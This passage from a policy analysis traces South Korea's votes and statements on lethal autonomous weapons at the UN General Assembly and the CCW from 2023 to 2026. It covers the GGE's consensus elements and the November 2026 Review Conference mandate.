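Supporters of voluntary norms argue that such norms allow progress where a treaty is blocked. Officials can agree on testing and training before they settle the harder question of what to prohibit, and governments new to the subject can learn about it before taking on obligations. South Korea's submission particularly stressed helping developing countries take part. It also described the UN discussions, REAIM, the US declaration and the GGE as "mutually reinforcing and complementary". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, likewise saw the spread of AI discussions across UN and other forums in 2025 as recognition that the issue needs a varied response.

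The opposing argument is that voluntary norms take up time and political attention that a treaty needs. A government can host a summit, endorse its principles and appear active while accepting no limit on its weapons. Mexico raised a related concern in 2025. It saw signs that the process was becoming a way to set norms of behaviour, and pointed to the imbalance between states that already use military AI and those that do not. If the states that already use it write the standards, their existing practices are likely to meet them.

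There is little evidence so far that the voluntary track has held back the talks on autonomous weapons. The GGE finished its set of elements in September 2026, after three REAIM summits and two UN resolutions on military AI. The resolutions also did not displace a general treaty on military AI, since no one was negotiating one. The voluntary track has a poor record of winning over reluctant powers. The United States left the consensus on voluntary principles after its change of administration, despite their non-binding form and South Korea's diplomacy.

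All five main nuclear powers, including the United States, Russia and China, have funded a new UN research centre on AI and security, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The centre was preparing a forum on military AI and voluntary guidelines for industry in October 2026.

South Korea asked for more common understanding of autonomous weapons in 2014 and 2018, and of military AI in 2025. It has helped to organise summits, exchanges and now a structured dialogue to produce that understanding, but the 2025 submission includes no test for whether states have reached it. Without such a test, a government can support every step of the process in good faith and still consider a binding rule premature whenever someone proposes one.

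## Votes in New York and conditions in Geneva, 2023 to 2026

South Korea and the Netherlands largely kept autonomous weapons out of their resolutions on military AI. Austria and its co-sponsors brought a separate resolution on LAWS to the General Assembly each year from 2023. South Korea voted for the first two, but the resolutions asked for more each year, from a report in 2023 to support for moving to negotiations in 2026.

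The table gives the votes for, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Text | Main request | First Committee | Full Assembly | South Korea's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | The Secretary-General should gather states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Yes in the full Assembly |
| 79/62 (2024) | Informal consultations in New York, open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Yes in the full Assembly |
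| 80/57 (2025) | The CCW should complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Not confirmed |
| Draft L.37 (2026) | The CCW should advance to negotiations on an instrument | 163–5–9 | Not confirmed | Not against in committee; otherwise not confirmed |

### Four resolutions

Both supporters and opponents of a treaty could agree to the 2023 request. South Korea and the United States voted for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) on 22 December, according to the vote record, while Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it. In the earlier committee vote, South Korea was not among the five opponents or eight abstainers listed in CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In the resolution's preamble, the General Assembly acknowledged the contribution of the 2023 summit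 in The Hague, which South Korea co-organised.

The 2024 resolution was more contentious because it took part of the discussion outside the CCW. The campaign that had written to South Korea's foreign minister in 2018, now called Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the planned consultations as the first in New York to include all states (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). Fifteen states abstained in the full Assembly on 2 December (UN General Assembly, record for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). They included Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, all of which had voted yes a year earlier.

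South Korea again voted yes. Poland did not, although it had sponsored the draft articles in Geneva with South Korea. States with very similar views on substance could therefore still vote differently in New York. The other sponsors, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, also voted yes, so the vote did not set South Korea apart from its main partners.

The General Assembly's 2025 resolution mentioned negotiations only as a later step. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* says the main request was for the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations". South Korea was not among the draft's 21 original sponsors. The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025, but the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives only the vote totals, so South Korea's vote is unconfirmed.

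The 2026 draft, L.37, was the first of the four texts to call for a move to negotiations without waiting for more preparatory work. It asked the CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on LAWS, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The First Committee approved it on 29 October, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voting against. South Korea did not join its US ally in opposing the draft, but whether it voted yes, abstained or did not vote is unconfirmed. This gap matters more than the one in the 2025 record because L.37 went further than the earlier texts. A yes vote would not have amounted to support for a treaty, since an "instrument" can be non-binding.

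### The conditions

South Korea explained the limits of its support in several documents, including *General exchange of views* (2024), a working paper for the CCW parties dated ten days after that year's committee vote. In it, South Korea called the GGE "the most appropriate forum" for LAWS and said it was essential for the parties to stay focused on the group's mandate. It supported explaining the talks to states outside the CCW and looked forward to the New York meeting as a contribution to the GGE's work. For more detail on the consultations, it referred readers to an explanation of vote it had delivered jointly with other states.

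When the consultations opened on 12 May 2025, South Korea joined 20 other states in warning that "a process outside the GGE would take us backwards rather than forwards". The Australian Mission to the United Nations published their joint statement as *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The 21 states argued that the GGE had the necessary military, technical and legal expertise and the best chance of producing something every state could accept. They saw the New York meeting as an opportunity to inform other governments about the Geneva talks and invite them to join the CCW. According to the statement, many of the 21 had made the same point in their submissions to the Secretary-General. The speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) shows that South Korea also spoke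 individually that day.

The May statement was about where to hold the talks, and states that signed it could still support negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. According to Reaching Critical Will, the 42 included France, Germany, Italy, Denmark and Finland. All five had signed the May statement alongside South Korea. The 42 also wanted to negotiate inside the CCW.

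South Korea and 14 other states gave a joint explanation of position, which the United Kingdom read out in the First Committee on 4 November 2025 (United Nations, *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting*, 2025). They said that any future negotiations must take place within the CCW and "must not prejudge the nature of their outcome", but did not say that negotiations should begin. They supported the resolution's call on the GGE to finish its work and looked forward to agreeing on next steps at the 2026 Review Conference.

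The explanation is poor evidence of how South Korea voted on the resolution two days later, because a government could endorse the explanation and still vote either way. Six of the 15 states (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Turkey) had abstained on the previous year's text.

Later that month South Korea warned against "hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion" in another working paper for the CCW parties, *General exchange of views* (2025). It did not say whose conclusion it meant, but it most likely meant the statement by the 42 states, because the parties had received it that autumn and the GGE still had a year to run. South Korea also welcomed the group's "substantive and constructive discussion" and urged the parties to redouble their efforts to reach consensus.

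### What the CCW condition does

A process outside the CCW was a realistic possibility. Governments had used separate processes to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and South Korea joined neither treaty. States that want strict rules can write them in such a process without the agreement of those that don't, whereas the CCW's consensus rule gives every party a veto. The CCW's most recent protocol dates from 2003, as Løvold notes. In October 2026, Belgium warned that failing to agree on a treaty mandate would significantly weaken confidence in the convention.

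A state can insist on the CCW and still want a treaty. In September 2026, Brazil and South Africa both argued for staying in the CCW and starting negotiations there, and Brazil specifically wanted a binding protocol. Russia, which opposes new rules, also called the CCW the best forum. South Korea's choice of forum is therefore weak evidence of which outcome it prefers, although it guarantees that the United States and Russia can block a treaty.

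The demand not to prejudge the outcome rules out a mandate that promises a treaty from the start, as well as one that excludes a treaty. In 2018, South Korea had said it was premature to negotiate a binding instrument. Its 2025 explanation allowed for negotiations that might end in one, but only if states did not commit to that result beforehand.

### The rolling text

While governments voted in New York, the GGE worked on a draft. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as delegations commented. In its 2024 working paper, South Korea called the text and the chair's efforts "highly valuable and constructive". The group met formally for 30 days over three years. In 2026 the chair circulated a new version in June, a draft report in July and further suggestions in August, with several rounds of informal consultations, according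 to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). When the last session opened on 31 August, he told delegations that they had the meeting room for only 30 more hours.

They adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains a machine-generated transcript of the debate. The agreed elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system and affirm that international humanitarian law applies. They also require human judgment and control to ensure that armies use these weapons lawfully, and set out measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability.

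South Korea had earlier argued that states should define their terms before negotiating. All the parties had now accepted a common description of LAWS, so this was no longer a good reason to put off negotiations. Delegations still disagreed about other things, such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review.

Several governments thought negotiators had conceded too much to reach consensus. Brazil said that every earlier version had referred to the reliability and predictability of autonomous weapons and to traceability in their use, but that the final text did not. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for making important last-minute changes. South Korean readers learned of the dispute from *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), which relayed a report that American and Russian diplomats had cut the words "predictable and reliable" during the last 15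 hours of talks. That report relied on anonymous sources. Brazil's statement confirms that the language was removed, but neither Brazil nor Austria named the countries responsible.

A border gun's software might recognise people well in clear weather but make unexpected mistakes in fog. The deleted wording would have required the army to operate the gun predictably and reliably. Under the final elements, according to in den Bosch, it must still be possible to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement still constrains the army, but a commander could understand that the gun is unreliable in fog and switch it on anyway. IHL would limit that decision, as it did before.

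Brazil also regretted that the elements do not acknowledge a prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The draft articles that South Korea co-sponsored in 2023 had included such a limit. If Brazil's reading is right, South Korea accepted a weaker text on this point in 2026. Governments with much stricter demands, such as Austria and Mexico, also joined the consensus.

South Korea told the preparatory committee that the report was "a remarkable collective achievement". It acknowledged differing views on "a number of critical issues" but did not list them or mention the deletions. Its comments on particular paragraphs in March and September 2026 would show more precisely what it wanted from the text, but their content is unclear.

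### Negotiate or keep discussing?

In its report, the GGE recommended that the parties endorse the elements at the Review Conference and decide there by consensus how the group should continue. The preparatory committee therefore spent much of its time discussing what the new mandate should be.

Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, among others, wanted a mandate to negotiate. Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Panama said the group should meet for no more than five days if the parties merely renewed the old mandate. France was willing to negotiate but would accept any mandate that could win consensus. Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". The United States asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply IHL to these weapons.

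South Korea did not choose between these options. It said that "future discussions" should continue within the CCW and that the parties could reach a "mutually acceptable outcome" on how to organise them. The word "discussions" is weak evidence that it preferred more talks to negotiations, because South Africa used the same word in the debate while asking for a negotiating mandate. It is more informative that South Korea neither supported nor opposed negotiations, even though it spoke after Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama had all called for them.

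South Korea put more weight on participation, stressing the importance of "bringing all major states into the process" so that the work would remain "practical, effective, and unified". It warned that competing efforts to write norms would undermine that work. On the same point, Singapore said that it shared the hope for binding rules, but that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of making and using LAWS stayed outside it. The Philippines answered that the issue concerned everyone and was not one for the great military powers to discuss mainly among themselves.

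South Korea's condition that major states be brought in could mean that they must take part in the talks, or that they must also agree to be bound. The United States, Russia and China already took part in the GGE, so on the first reading the parties had met the condition and could have started negotiating a treaty. On the second, South Korea is in effect waiting for the United States and Russia to change their minds.

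### The Review Conference

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on LAWS, tried to settle the matter in advance. On 23 October 2026 he circulated a proposed mandate to negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the two years, Løvold reported. Seven countries had asked for 25 days and a draft by the end of 2027. South Korea had asked states a year earlier not to prejudge the nature of the outcome. Schialer's proposal did so, because a protocol would bind the states that joined it. It is unclear whether South Korea objected, as the consultations were private.

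The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the campaign's monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, had separately counted more than 70 states that saw the GGE's elements as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. It is unconfirmed whether either count includes South Korea.

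Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reported that the 128 parties could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties told the GGE to continue drafting an instrument until 2028 and, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, left the group to recommend whether it should be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weakened outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

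The headlines differed over whether this was an agreement or a failure, and both descriptions are fair. The group, which previously had to formulate elements, must now draft the instrument itself by a deadline. But the parties removed the promise of a protocol, the part of Schialer's proposal that treaty supporters most wanted to keep.

The outcome closely matches South Korea's stated preferences. The work stays in the GGE, the major powers remain involved, and the mandate does not prejudge the instrument's legal nature. This match does not show that South Korea brought about the result, because every other party also accepted the mandate and the reported opposition to a stronger one came from elsewhere. It is unclear what South Korea said at the conference, so the comparison relies on its earlier statements.

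The GGE will again need consensus to recommend whether an instrument should be legally binding. A single government could block a recommendation for a treaty, and supporters of a treaty could refuse to endorse a voluntary text. South Korea can leave its position on the question open until the group takes up that recommendation.
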